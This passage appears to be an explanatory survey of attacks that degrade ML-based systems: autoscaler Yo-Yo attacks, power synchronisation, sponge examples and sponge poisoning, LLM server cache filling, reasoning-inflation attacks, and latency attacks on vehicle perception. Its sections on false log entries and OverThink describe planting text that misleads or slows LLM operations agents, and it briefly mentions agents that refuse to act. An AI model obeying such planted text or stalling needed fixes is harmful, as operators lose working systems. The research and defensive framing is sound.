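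### Making an autoscaler swing back and forth

An autoscaler adds servers when demand for a service rises and removes them when it falls. *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) showed that an attacker who sends traffic in bursts can damage the service's performance as well as increase its owner's bill. Many people had believed that autoscaling limited the harm from a flooding attack to the bill, because the service would stay up. *Yo-Yo Attack* (Sides, Bremler-Barr and Rosensweig, 2015) had introduced and named the burst technique.

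The attack exploits the time that new servers take to start. The attacker sends a burst of traffic, which overloads the service until the extra servers are ready. Then the attacker stops, and the owner pays for idle servers until the autoscaler removes them. Once they are gone, the attacker sends another burst.

Take a service that normally needs 10 servers. An attacker sends enough traffic to occupy another 20, the extra servers take 3 minutes to start, and the autoscaler removes them 10 minutes after the burst ends. If the attacker sends traffic for 3 minutes out of every 15:

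- during each burst, 10 servers face enough work for 30
- the attacker's average load is 20 × 3/15 = 4 servers' worth
- the owner pays for an average of 20 × 10/15 ≈ 13 extra servers

Users get poor service a fifth of the time, and the owner's average bill more than doubles. A steady flood of the same strength would require the attacker to send five times as much traffic, and it would stop degrading service once the extra servers had started.

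The attacker only has to send traffic to a public service, and needs no account with the cloud provider or knowledge of a model. The attacker can probably tell from response times when the extra servers are ready. The target can be an ordinary rule, such as "add a server when average processor use exceeds 70%". Bremler-Barr and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Amazon's EC2 cloud. Ben David and Bremler-Barr later tested it in *Kubernetes Autoscaling* on Google Cloud against Kubernetes, widely used software that runs containers across a group of machines. Containers start faster than VMs, but a cluster that runs out of room still has to wait for new VMs. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler (2023) extended the research to applications made of many small services that scale separately.

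A learned autoscaler isn't necessarily safer. *SPARK* (2026), which introduces a Kubernetes tool, criticises existing autoscalers, including predictive ones, for failing to separate legitimate traffic from malicious traffic and so adding servers for both. The tool scales only for traffic it classifies as legitimate.

*Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) also uses machine learning to recognise an attack. In one example, the maximum number of copies of a web server drops from five to one when an attack begins. This keeps the bill down, but real users must share the one remaining copy with any attack traffic that gets through. If the model mistakes a busy day for an attack, the defence itself causes an outage. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how faults can also cause autoscalers to misallocate resources.

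Financial damage can also make a service unavailable. *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (2019) describes attackers who send a modest number of requests over a long period to run up a service's costs. The owner may take the service down if they can no longer afford it.

### Synchronized load on a shared power supply

*Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* also covers attacks that consume a cloud's electrical energy and power. In 2014, Xu and colleagues raised the related possibility that an attacker could synchronize load on servers whose power supply the provider had oversubscribed. The attacker could do this by renting VMs on many of the servers and making their power use peak at the same moment. The number of servers behind a circuit breaker depends on a forecast, although the breaker's own limit is fixed and not learned.

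Azure's existing power controls make the outcome less severe than a blackout. Kumbhare and colleagues explain that each group of servers has a power budget, and a server may use more than an even share of it as long as the group's total stays within the budget. If the group is about to exceed the budget, every server must limit its power use to an even share.

Suppose 20 servers share a budget of 6,000 watts, an even share of 300 watts each, and normally draw 250 watts each. An attacker with VMs on ten of them pushes those ten to 400 watts, which raises the total to 6,500. Azure's hardware then slows those ten servers until each draws 300 watts, which reduces the total to 5,500. The breaker doesn't trip, and the other ten servers keep their normal speed because they were already below 300 watts. However, innocent VMs that share a server with the attacker's are slowed too.

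The criticality predictions described earlier could help, because the hardware would slow the attacker's VMs first if the model classed them as non-critical. But if the provider treats all outside customers' VMs as critical, the attacker's VMs get the same protection as other customers'.

Kumbhare and colleagues set the budgets from records of past power use, so that capping stays rare and mild. Those records may not include deliberate attempts to synchronize the load. They tested their system on production-type hardware in an isolated environment to measure how capping affects performance, so the results don't show how it would handle an attacker who repeats the peak every few minutes. Such an attacker would need many VMs behind the same power supply, but customers can't normally see how a datacenter is wired.

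### False entries in the logs

Some operators now use agents built on large language models to investigate and fix problems in their IT systems. These agents read telemetry, including written logs, and may be able to restart a service or undo a recent update. Outsiders write part of what the agents read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that logs reproduce names and request details that a visitor chooses, such as the text a browser sends to identify itself.

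An attacker can reach the model without an account, for example by sending a request that causes an error and contains a sentence that looks like a diagnosis. An agent that takes the sentence for a real diagnosis might undo a harmless update. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* compares this to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model will read.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, concludes that the more common danger in IT operations is an agent that carries out a bad fix faster, or delays a good one by refusing to act or misjudging the problem. It identifies the 2025 study AIOpsDoom as a direct test of manipulated telemetry on operations agents. Much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents that use software tools. The survey also cites a comparison of 3,250 attack scenarios in which the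 way developers connected a model to its tools changed how attackers could reach it, but cautions that the comparison does not estimate safety in production.

The survey recommends checking each claim against independent measurements. For example, if a log entry gives a memory leak as the cause, the host's own record of memory use should confirm it.

The models that place VMs are harder to fool in this way because they mostly use measurements from the provider's hosts. But customers still determine those measurements by what they run. If a customer keeps a VM nearly idle for weeks, the telemetry is accurate, and a model could reasonably predict that the customer's next VM will be idle too. A provider can't ignore customer history without making its predictions much less precise. Coach's regular checks would catch a sudden change in use, but only after the VM was on the host.

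### Would a provider's ordinary defences be enough?

Cloud providers isolate customers from each other, limit how much each can rent and keep their models private. These measures might prevent anyone from carrying out these attacks.

Isolation keeps one customer from reading another's data, but customers on an oversubscribed host still share cores, memory or power by design. In Microsoft's tests of Coach, VMs slowed down because of a neighbour's memory use, although the neighbour hadn't bypassed any isolation. Reserving capacity for each customer would help, but providers oversubscribe so that they can reserve less.

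Quotas are more useful against some attacks than others. An attacker can overload a single host by using up its remaining capacity, which may be well within a normal customer's quota. A power attack needs VMs on many servers, so a quota on new accounts would make it harder and more expensive. Quotas on renting VMs don't affect a Yo-Yo attacker, who rents nothing from the victim's provider. The owner of the service can control spending by limiting how many servers the autoscaler adds, but this doesn't protect users from the attack.

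Secrecy is the strongest part of the objection. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes "invisible" machine-learning systems, whose ordinary users can't observe the model's decisions directly. One example is a network manager that allocates bandwidth. Its users may not know whether their behaviour changed anything, or when and why it did. An attacker in that position would struggle to find the boundaries that Salmi and Bogucka's attacker locates with fake requests.

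Anderson, a co-author who also presented the Azure exercise, doesn't consider secrecy sufficient. He said in a 2021 talk that assuming internal models are safe is "security by obscurity". The Azure team got past the secrecy because the training data was open to anyone who could log in. A public cloud customer wouldn't have that access, so the exercise provides little evidence about what one could achieve.

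Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort, which in practice mostly means simple tactics and guesswork. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asks why defenders should prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get through. By that reasoning, an extortionist who wants to take down a website would try a flood or a Yo-Yo attack long before studying a scheduler. A disgruntled employee, or a group that has already stolen an employee's password, might choose to attack the scheduler instead.

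Researchers have also given little attention to models like those that place VMs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% covered only neural networks in their experiments, and 63% focused on computer vision. Most of the allocation systems described earlier instead use decision trees or simple statistics.

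The Azure exercise is a documented attack on a real allocation model, but the model's owner authorised it. Of the eight cases in the *Case Studies Page*, an early version of MITRE's case list, it is the only one about allocation. Microsoft reported it, and the page lists no public source. None of the studies of allocation models discussed above reports a criminal attack on one. Burst attacks on online services do happen, according to Ben David and Bremler-Barr, but one can't tell from a burst of traffic alone whether the attacker was targeting the autoscaler.

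The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. A victim would notice a slow VM, and the provider would find in its records a valid request, a normal placement and a forecast that was too low, an error providers see every day.

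## Inputs that make a model slower and costlier to run

The Azure red team disrupted a service by making a model's predictions wrong. A latency attack instead increases the computation needed to make a prediction, which is possible only if that computation depends on an input's content as well as its size.

Many models are hard to slow down by changing their input. A standard image classifier resizes every picture to the same dimensions, then calls for the same multiplications whatever the picture shows. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes the number of operations in such a network as essentially independent of its input. The decision trees that place VMs are also hard to slow down, because a tree can't make more comparisons than its longest branch contains. The exceptions are mainly models that take shortcuts on easy inputs and models that write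 text.

### Why equal inputs can cost different amounts of work

Some specialised chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero, which contribute nothing to the result. Many neural networks produce zeros through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative activation (a number passed from one layer to the next) with zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that, on average, 44% of a network's operations involved a zero. An input that leaves fewer zeros makes these chips do more work. Ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally don't skip scattered zeros, according to Gu and colleagues, so the same input would barely affect them.

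Other networks can stop early. After the first few layers, a small classifier makes a prediction, and if its confidence is high enough, the network skips the remaining layers. Suppose a network has exits after 20%, 50% and 100% of its layers, and 70%, 20% and 10% of ordinary images leave at those exits, respectively. The average ordinary image then takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 34% of the full computation. An image altered to keep every early prediction below the confidence threshold takes all of it, or about 2.9 times the average.

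Language models vary the most in how much computation each input takes. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until they produce an end marker, and each token takes another pass through the model. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore takes 100 times as many passes as an answer of 20, even if the questions are equally long.

Skipping zeros and exiting early reduce a model's average computation but not its maximum. An attack can only undo these savings, so if a shortcut saves a third of the work, losing it multiplies the work by at most 1.5. Output length is limited only by the maximum that the operator or the model's design sets.

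### Measuring the effect

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

AF(x) = M(x) ÷ median of M(x₀) for all x₀ in B(x)

Here x is the attacked input and M is the quantity being measured, such as time, energy or the number of tokens. B(x) is a set of harmless inputs that should be similar to x in task and length, and should be tested with the same model, settings and hardware. If the attacker started from a particular harmless input, the value of M for that input can replace the median.

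Suppose five comparable requests take 40, 45, 50, 60 and 400 milliseconds, and the attacked one takes 1,500. The median is 50, so the amplification factor is 30. With the average, 119, the factor would be under 13 because of one slow request. Researchers also have to choose the comparison set without looking at how long the attacked input took or how much output it produced, because otherwise the attack would influence its own baseline.

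A reported increase applies only to the quantity measured. A model that generates 30 times as many tokens won't necessarily take 30 times as long, because the time also depends on other factors, such as moving data in and out of memory. A very large relative increase can also come from a very small baseline, so a report should include the baseline.

### Sponge examples and language models

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced inputs designed to increase the time and energy a model uses. They proposed two ways to do this, making the model process or produce more tokens and leaving fewer zeros in its calculations for the hardware to skip.

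Unusual text produces more tokens because language models store common words whole but break up unfamiliar ones. For example, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens. Changing one letter raises this to 7, and a 16-character string of letters separated by slashes becomes 16. Unusual text can also make a translation model produce a much longer output. Researchers found texts that take long to process by repeatedly combining and altering the slowest ones from a large pool. An attacker who can only send requests and time the replies can use the same method.

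The increase varied greatly between tasks. These are some of the results when the researchers had full access to the model:

| Task | Input size in characters | Increase in GPU time | Increase in GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 20.6× | 26.6× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 3.9× | 4.3× |
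| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 26.5× | 30.8× |

The paper's often-quoted figure of 30 therefore applies only to the worst-affected tasks. Attackers who couldn't test the target also did much less damage. Texts designed for one translator took it 26 to 43 times as long to process as ordinary text, depending on the hardware, but took three other translators only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long.

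Random strings also took longer to process. On the pronoun task, 50 random characters took about 10 times as long as ordinary text. A fault that corrupts text on its way to a model could therefore slow the model down without any attacker.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial translation service. Ordinary requests averaged about 1 millisecond, but the researchers raised the response time to as much as 6 seconds with inputs of just 50 characters. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase compares the slowest attacked request with the average ordinary one, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical attacked request slowed down. Slow texts were sometimes fast when sent again, probably because the service had stored the answers, but the search kept finding new slow texts.

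The researchers sent one request at a time, at night, to limit disruption, and reported the problem to Microsoft. Their experiments showed that a stranger could make a commercial model do far more work per request. They didn't measure whether other customers had to wait.

### A much smaller effect on image classifiers

Shumailov and colleagues increased the energy use of image classifiers by only 1–3% in a simulation of a chip that skips multiplications by zero. On a GPU, the differences were too small to measure reliably.

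Their figures for ResNet-18, a common classifier, suggest why. An ordinary image already used 87% of the energy it would need on a chip with no shortcuts, so even an image that removed the whole saving would raise consumption by only about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). The best attack raised the share of non-zero activations after ReLU from 60% to 69%, which increased energy use by 3%.

*The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) reports in one sentence that an attempt to reproduce the original results failed and that the complete code was not public. It doesn't specify which results the researchers tried to reproduce or how far off they were. Gu and colleagues cite this failure and also write that the study found an increase of at most about 3%, but that figure comes from the original paper.

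Müller and Quiring (2024) had more success in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. They wrote their own versions of both image attacks and tested them on the same seven classifiers. On average, the share of non-zero activations came within 4 percentage points of the original results. They didn't measure energy, so their work supports the mechanism but not the 1–3% energy figure.

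They also found that the attack images share large areas of flat colour. The early layers of a classifier respond to patterns such as edges, so their responses to a flat area are all close to zero. Batch normalisation, the next step in these networks, rescales and shifts the responses. In the networks they studied, the shift more often pushes values near zero above it than below, so ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves most of them unchanged. A detailed image produces a wider spread of responses, many of which stay negative and are set to zero.

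An attacker hardly needs to search for such inputs. Müller and Quiring generated nearly plain images almost instantly, and these left 71% of activations non-zero on ResNet-18. The original methods reached 67% and took between 23 minutes and more than two hours per image. Ordinary photographs with a lot of sky or open water can have a similar effect, but an energy increase of a few per cent is unlikely to make a classifier miss a deadline. Attacks that delay perception in vehicles mostly exploit other stages of the software.

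The effect is larger in spiking neural networks, which some low-power sensors use. Their units send a signal only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold, so energy use depends largely on how active the units are. Raptis and Stratigopoulos increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98% of predictions unchanged, but this required a separate calculation for each input. A single pattern that an attacker could apply to every input would be much easier to use in practice, but it increased operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. Even this smaller increase could shorten the time between charges for a battery-powered sensor that runs all day.

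### Planting the slowdown during training

An attacker using sponge examples has to get each one to the model. In sponge poisoning, the attacker interferes with training so that the model is slower and uses more energy on everyone's ordinary inputs. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays another company to train a model. The customer checks the model's accuracy before using it but may not check how many of its activations are zero.

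Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error. The attacker changes the objective to

prediction error − λ × number of non-zero activations

so that training also rewards the model for keeping its units active. The weight λ determines how much the attacker cares about cost relative to accuracy. The second term needs to apply to only a small share of the training examples. This makes the attack possible in federated learning, where many participants train a model together and the attacker controls only some of the updates.

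Gu and colleagues report that, in simulations by Cinà and colleagues, the attack increased energy use by up to about 1.57 times when the attacker controlled 5–15% of the training updates. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original.

te Lintelo and colleagues ran the published code on more kinds of models and found increases of anywhere from 0.1% to 38.6%. The largest came from a classifier called VGG-16, whose accuracy fell from 55% to 44%, enough for a customer's acceptance test to notice. ResNet-18 was a better target from the attacker's point of view. On photographs of German road signs, its energy use rose by 13.6% and its accuracy fell only from 93% to 92%.

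Their own attack, SkipSponge, alters an already trained model. It raises some of the constants the model adds before ReLU, so that fewer of ReLU's inputs are negative, and it needs less than 1% of the training data. It increased energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%. This was less than sponge poisoning achieved on classifiers of colour photographs, but more than on classifiers of handwritten digits and on all the tested models that generate or reconstruct images. The researchers let the attack reduce a classifier's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. An insider or someone who publishes altered copies of popular models could use it.

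These percentages all come from simulated chips, and they measure energy use, not time. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of poisoned models on real phones. The results suggest that phones with newer machine-learning accelerators may be more vulnerable than older phones without them. This makes sense if the newer chips rely more on skipping zeros, because poisoning would then remove more of their savings.

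The slowdown in a poisoned model is easy to miss because it affects ordinary requests too, so an operator who compares requests with one another will see no difference. Comparing the poisoned model with a clean one would reveal the slowdown, but the customer may never have had a clean one.

### Pushing work from devices to the cloud

Some systems run the early layers of a neural network on a device and the rest in the cloud. The device returns an answer if an early exit is confident enough and otherwise sends its intermediate results to the cloud. This saves time and network traffic as long as most inputs are easy.

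DeepSloth is an attack on networks with early exits. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which it altered images so that the device could hardly ever answer alone:

| Set of images | Share sent to the cloud under attack | Average latency before | Average latency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 96% | 0.5 ms | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 99.97% | 7.4 ms | about 11 ms |

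The attack multiplies average latency by about 22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, although the final latency is the same. If an image sent to the cloud takes about 11 milliseconds and the device's own time is negligible, the normal average of 0.5 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 means that the device handled about 95% of the images itself. The normal average of 7.4 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet suggests that about two thirds of the images already went to the cloud, so the attack could slow down fewer of them.

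A delay of 11 milliseconds is harmless in most applications. The greater risk may be that a device that could usually process images on its own now needs a working connection for almost every one, and has no confident answer if the network fails.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, DeepSloth also reduced accuracy by 75–99%, so an operator who monitored accuracy could detect it. Other attacks on shortcuts are harder to notice. DeSparsify, for example, targets image models that discard unimportant parts of a picture. It increased their arithmetic by 44–100% without changing their predictions. In one study of a language model with early exits, attacks designed only to cause wrong answers also slowed the model down.

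GateDrain applies the same idea to a shared service. In the systems it targets, devices send inputs to a shared cloud model when their confidence is low. An attacker who lowers a device's confidence adds work to the cloud's queue and delays other users.

Suppose 100 cameras each process 10 images a second and send 20% of them to a cloud model that can handle 300 images a second. The normal load is 200 images a second. If an attacker makes 20 of the cameras produce low-confidence results for every image, those cameras send 200 images a second and the other 80 still send 160. The total of 360 exceeds the cloud model's capacity even though no camera exceeds its own allowance, and the owners of the 80 unaffected cameras have to wait too.

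### Filling a language-model server

Language-model servers are particularly exposed to this kind of interference because they handle many requests at once on the same hardware. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, the server keeps intermediate results for every token of each active request in a key-value (KV) cache. The cache takes up limited accelerator memory, and a scheduler decides which requests may use it.

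A server whose cache holds 100,000 tokens can work on 100 ordinary requests at once if each needs 1,000 tokens. If an attacker's ten requests grow to 8,000 tokens each, they occupy 80,000 tokens and leave room for only 20 ordinary requests. The others wait, even if the processors are not fully used. Some servers respond to a full cache by removing a request in progress and recalculating its results later, which adds work when the server is already short of capacity.

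The Fill and Squeeze attack sends requests that put pressure on both the cache and the scheduler. Unlike a sponge example, it targets the software that shares the model among users. The attacker's own requests needn't be especially slow, as long as they slow down other users' requests.

Measuring only the amplification factor of a single input would miss much of this harm. Gu and colleagues recommend also measuring how long harmless users wait during the attack, including the 99th-percentile wait (P99), and how many useful requests the server completes. The average wait can hide long delays that affect a small share of requests. If 2% of harmless requests take 30 seconds instead of 1, the average rises only to about 1.6 seconds, but the P99 rises to 30 seconds.

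Inputs that make a model use more energy could also cause errors in the forecasts that cloud providers use to share machines and power. An attacker who sends them to a customer's public chatbot can increase the power its servers draw without renting a VM from the provider. If the provider has oversubscribed its power supply based on the chatbot's past use, the forecast will then be too low. None of the studies discussed here tested this combination, but Shumailov and colleagues found that their inputs could heat a GPU enough that it slowed itself down, and sometimes crashed its drivers.

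### Making a model think for too long

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This often improves the answer, but it gives an attacker much more output to inflate, and the user may see only a short reply. Gu and colleagues cite ReasoningBomb, a recent attack in which a single harmless-looking prompt reportedly made a model generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

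A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 10 seconds to produce 500 tokens of reasoning and 400 seconds to produce 20,000, an amplification factor of 40. The request also occupies a growing part of the server's cache throughout those 400 seconds.

An attacker may not need to send a model the prompt to slow it down. The OverThink attack lengthens a model's reasoning through documents or other material the model reads while answering someone else's question. The person who asked waits longer and pays for the extra tokens, though the answer may still be correct. An agent that manages a datacenter could be exposed in the same way if it reasons about logs that outsiders can write to. It might diagnose an outage correctly, but only after the outage has spread.

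Long reasoning is poor evidence of an attack, since working out a difficult proof or diagnosing a fault that involves several systems may take thousands of steps. Capping every request at 5,000 tokens limits the harm an attacker can do, but it also cuts off an engineer whose problem needs 6,000.

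## Attacks that delay perception in autonomous vehicles

Altering an image hardly slows down a standard image classifier, but it can slow down a vehicle's camera software, which takes longer to process its neural network's output when the network detects more objects. An attacker who makes the network detect hundreds of nonexistent objects can delay every later step, including braking.

### From camera frame to brakes

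Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, describe the usual stages:

1. A detector, which is a neural network, proposes boxes around possible objects in the frame. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score.
2. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates, because a detector usually proposes several boxes for each object.
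3. A tracker matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames and estimates how fast each one is moving.
4. Planning software combines this with data from other sensors and decides whether to steer, brake or carry on.

NMS discards boxes with low confidence and sorts the rest. It keeps the most confident box, removes any others of the same class that overlap it too much, then repeats this with the next remaining box. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted 2 pixels to the side, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, NMS removes the less confident box.

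Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes ordinary duplicate boxes quickly, which leaves few comparisons to make. But if an attacker creates *n* boxes that barely overlap, NMS can't remove any of them and has to make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons to check every pair. That is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

The tracker's work also grows. It builds a table with a row for each object it is tracking and a column for each new detection, then searches for the best overall set of matches. According to Gu and colleagues, the search time can grow with the cube of the number of tracked objects or new detections, whichever is larger.

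False tracks also outlast the frames that created them. A tracker keeps lost objects temporarily because a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van may reappear. Common default settings allow 300 detections per frame and keep a lost object for 30 frames, which is one second of video at 30 frames per second. In the worst case, an attacker who supplied 300 new phantom objects in every frame could fill the tracker with 300 × 30 = 9,000 tracks. The table comparing the next frame's 300 detections with those tracks would then have 2.7 million cells. The limit of 300 doesn't prevent this because it applies to each frame separately.

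### Overloading the duplicate filter

The early attacks targeted non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Phantom Sponges* (2023) presents a single pattern that an attacker can add to many images to create phantom objects. Muller and colleagues report that the pattern increased detection time by 45% with the most common form of NMS.

The attack in *Overload* (2023) computes a separate alteration for each image and places phantom objects in emptier areas, where they overlap less. It made YOLOv5, a widely used detector, take up to ten times as long on a small Nvidia board. But each altered image took about three minutes to produce, so the attack couldn't keep up with a live camera.

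More boxes don't always cause a proportionate delay. Gu and colleagues describe a later attack called Groundswell, which raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible pairs grew roughly 36,000-fold, but the total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, probably because a GPU can make many comparisons at once. The detector also found only 18% of the objects it had found before the attack. With a milder version, the detector still found 64% of them, and processing took 24 milliseconds, within the researchers' 30-millisecond budget.

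An attacker can also overload NMS without changing the image. In one experiment, researchers slowed a detector by a factor of up to 20.4 by flipping 31 bits in the memory holding its parameters. To do this to a car, an attacker would need a way to tamper with the memory of its onboard computer.

### SlowTrack

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the tracker as well. It makes groups of phantoms appear in turn in different parts of the picture. The tracker can't match a new group to the earlier ones, so it starts new tracks while still keeping the tracks of the earlier phantoms. Each group reappears before the tracker would have deleted its tracks.

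Tests of the attack covered four combinations of detector and tracker, two sets of video and three desktop GPUs. Averaged over all the tests, tracking time increased by 453.8 times its normal value, and the time for the whole pipeline by 28.4 times. The increase for the whole pipeline is much smaller because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time. In one test, processing took 1,082 milliseconds per frame instead of about 21.

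One tracker, FairMOT, strongly affected the tracking average, which would be about 210 without its three results on one set of videos. Gu and colleagues describe a later test on a small Nvidia computer with a different detector and tracker. Tracking took 139.9 milliseconds in that test instead of 3.27, or about 43 times as long.

The attack was also conspicuous in that test. The average number of tracks rose from about 20 to nearly 1,700, and a standard score for tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1. A car can't calculate its accuracy while driving because it has no correct answers to compare with, but its software could easily count the tracks.

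To find out whether such delays cause crashes, Ma and colleagues used Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In one scenario, another vehicle changed lanes in front of the car. In the other, the car approached an intersection with a stop sign. There were no crashes without an attack. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a crash, with 20 runs behind each figure:

| Tracker | SlowTrack | Overload | Phantom Sponges |
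|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 95% | 35% | 15% |
| FairMOT | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| ByteTrack | 85% | 40% | 0% |
| BoT-SORT | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 95% | 41% | 20% |

The two earlier attacks have an average crash rate of about 30%, which the paper uses for comparison. The paper's introduction gives SlowTrack's crash rate as 70%, but the detailed results support 95%.

Ma and colleagues measured the delays separately and then added them to the simulated car's perception, so the car never processed an altered image. They write that they used the delays measured with SORT, yet they list different crash rates for all four trackers. The crash rates also don't consistently rise with the measured delays. Overload delayed perception by about 3.2 seconds with BoT-SORT, and 50% of runs ended in a crash, while SlowTrack delayed it by only 0.6 seconds with ByteTrack, and 85% did. The simulations are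 good evidence that delays of this size can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for the exact crash rates.

SlowTrack also requires detailed knowledge of the detector and the ability to alter frames between the camera and the software. An attacker with that access could probably just hold the frames back.

### Patterns projected onto walls and roads

An attacker who uses a projector doesn't need to break into the car's computer. In *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the SlowTrack team used a $500 projector to cast patterns onto surfaces in a parking lot. They filmed the scene from the viewpoint of a car making a U-turn or a left turn, then ran the videos through perception software on three workstations.

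The projected patterns caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds per frame, with individual results ranging from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds. Tracking accounted for 99% of the delay. Patterns inserted digitally into videos caused an average delay of 8.3 seconds. The projected patterns were less effective partly because they could cover only some of the camera's view. SlowTrack and Phantom Sponges, which the researchers adapted for the projector, caused average delays of less than 0.3 seconds.

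As with SlowTrack, the crashes happened only in simulators. Gu and colleagues took the tracker with the shortest delays, an average of about 0.9 seconds in the parking lot, and added its delay to a simulated car's perception. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 10 metres in that time. The attack succeeded in 58 of 60 runs, or 97%. They list this as a collision rate, but in half of the runs they tested whether the car would drive past a stop sign.

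Muller and colleagues developed a similar attack called DetStorm, which uses its own camera to choose a pattern for each surface and updates the patterns as the scene changes. They measured delays of up to 8.1 seconds in real-world experiments. They ran timing tests on five GPU models, using hardware that included embedded boards and an autonomous vehicle's computing equipment.

DetStorm's collisions also happened in simulation, where a delay of 0.27 seconds could be enough to cause one. In the SlowPerception simulations, the adapted versions of earlier attacks caused delays of around 0.3 seconds but succeeded in only 2 of 120 runs. The two teams' different driving software and scenarios probably explain much of the difference.

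A projector can't put an image on open sky, and its light has to compete with the sun and street lamps. The parking-lot tests covered two light levels. An attacker would also have to keep the pattern in the camera's view as the car moves. SlowPerception proposes projecting it from a nearby vehicle or a drone.

### Laser sensors and messages from other cars

Researchers have also found ways to slow detection that uses LiDAR, a sensor on many autonomous vehicles that measures distances with laser pulses. SlowLiDAR, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe, makes small changes to the measured points. It increased the running time of six popular LiDAR pipelines. Its designers had to approximate some preprocessing steps mathematically because the usual methods for designing an attack don't work through them. The tests were digital and didn't involve a vehicle or measure running time on a vehicle's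 own computer.

Cars may also use cooperative perception, in which they share sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects its own sensors can't see. The receiving car combines the shared data with its own before it looks for objects, so another participant can affect how much computation the car has to do.

The attack in *CP-FREEZER* (2025) sends altered data in vehicle-to-vehicle messages. Gu and colleagues report that it increased processing time by a factor of more than 90, to over 3 seconds per frame, and succeeded every time on a testbed with real vehicles. This is stronger evidence than a simulation provides, although a testbed is more controlled than a public road.

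An attacker using this method has to send messages that the target accepts, but doesn't need a projector or line of sight to the camera. A car that doesn't use other vehicles' sensor data isn't exposed to this attack. The attack also has to allow for messages arriving at slightly different times.

### Would these attacks work on an unknown car?

Most of these researchers knew which detector they were attacking. In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and two colleagues tested four published attacks under more realistic conditions and concluded that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". Two of the three also worked on DetStorm and CP-FREEZER, so they don't dismiss latency attacks in general.

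Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covered 15 YOLO models and 7 hardware platforms. The four attacks were Overload, Phantom Sponges and two related methods. Gu and colleagues give the main results:

- An attack designed for one YOLO version didn't work on another version, or even on a larger or smaller model of the same version.
- The patterns meant to work on any image failed when the researchers switched to a different dataset, even if both datasets showed roads.
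- Converting a detector to another file format didn't stop the attacks.

SlowPerception has a similar weakness. In a digital test, a pattern designed for YOLOv5 delayed the pipeline by about 4 seconds with that detector but had essentially no effect with YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. A pattern designed for all three caused delays of 3 to 7 seconds with each. An attacker may therefore only need to narrow a car's detector down to a few candidates.

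EVADE reached its conclusion about timing less directly, by timing NMS on artificial sets of boxes instead of timing every attack on every platform. It compared the results with budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, the detectors couldn't supply enough boxes to exceed those budgets. On a CPU, the outcome depended on the detector. YOLOv5 can pass 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough for a delay of 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 can pass only 8,000, which kept the delay under 500 milliseconds.

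Groundswell's 41 milliseconds is within a 100-millisecond budget but exceeds a 30-millisecond one. Muller and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as acceptable for the whole system, from sensing to response. But at 30 frames per second, software that takes more than 33 milliseconds per image has to skip frames or fall behind.

Other tests showed larger effects on accelerated software. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that Overload lengthened the running time of two YOLO models by a factor of 1.1 to 13.5, even after they were converted to faster formats. Leaving NMS out of the conversion may have worsened the slowdown, but an accelerated version of NMS also took longer with more boxes. At a factor of 13.5, a detector that normally takes 5 milliseconds would take 67.5, missing a 33-millisecond deadline but meeting a 100-millisecond one.

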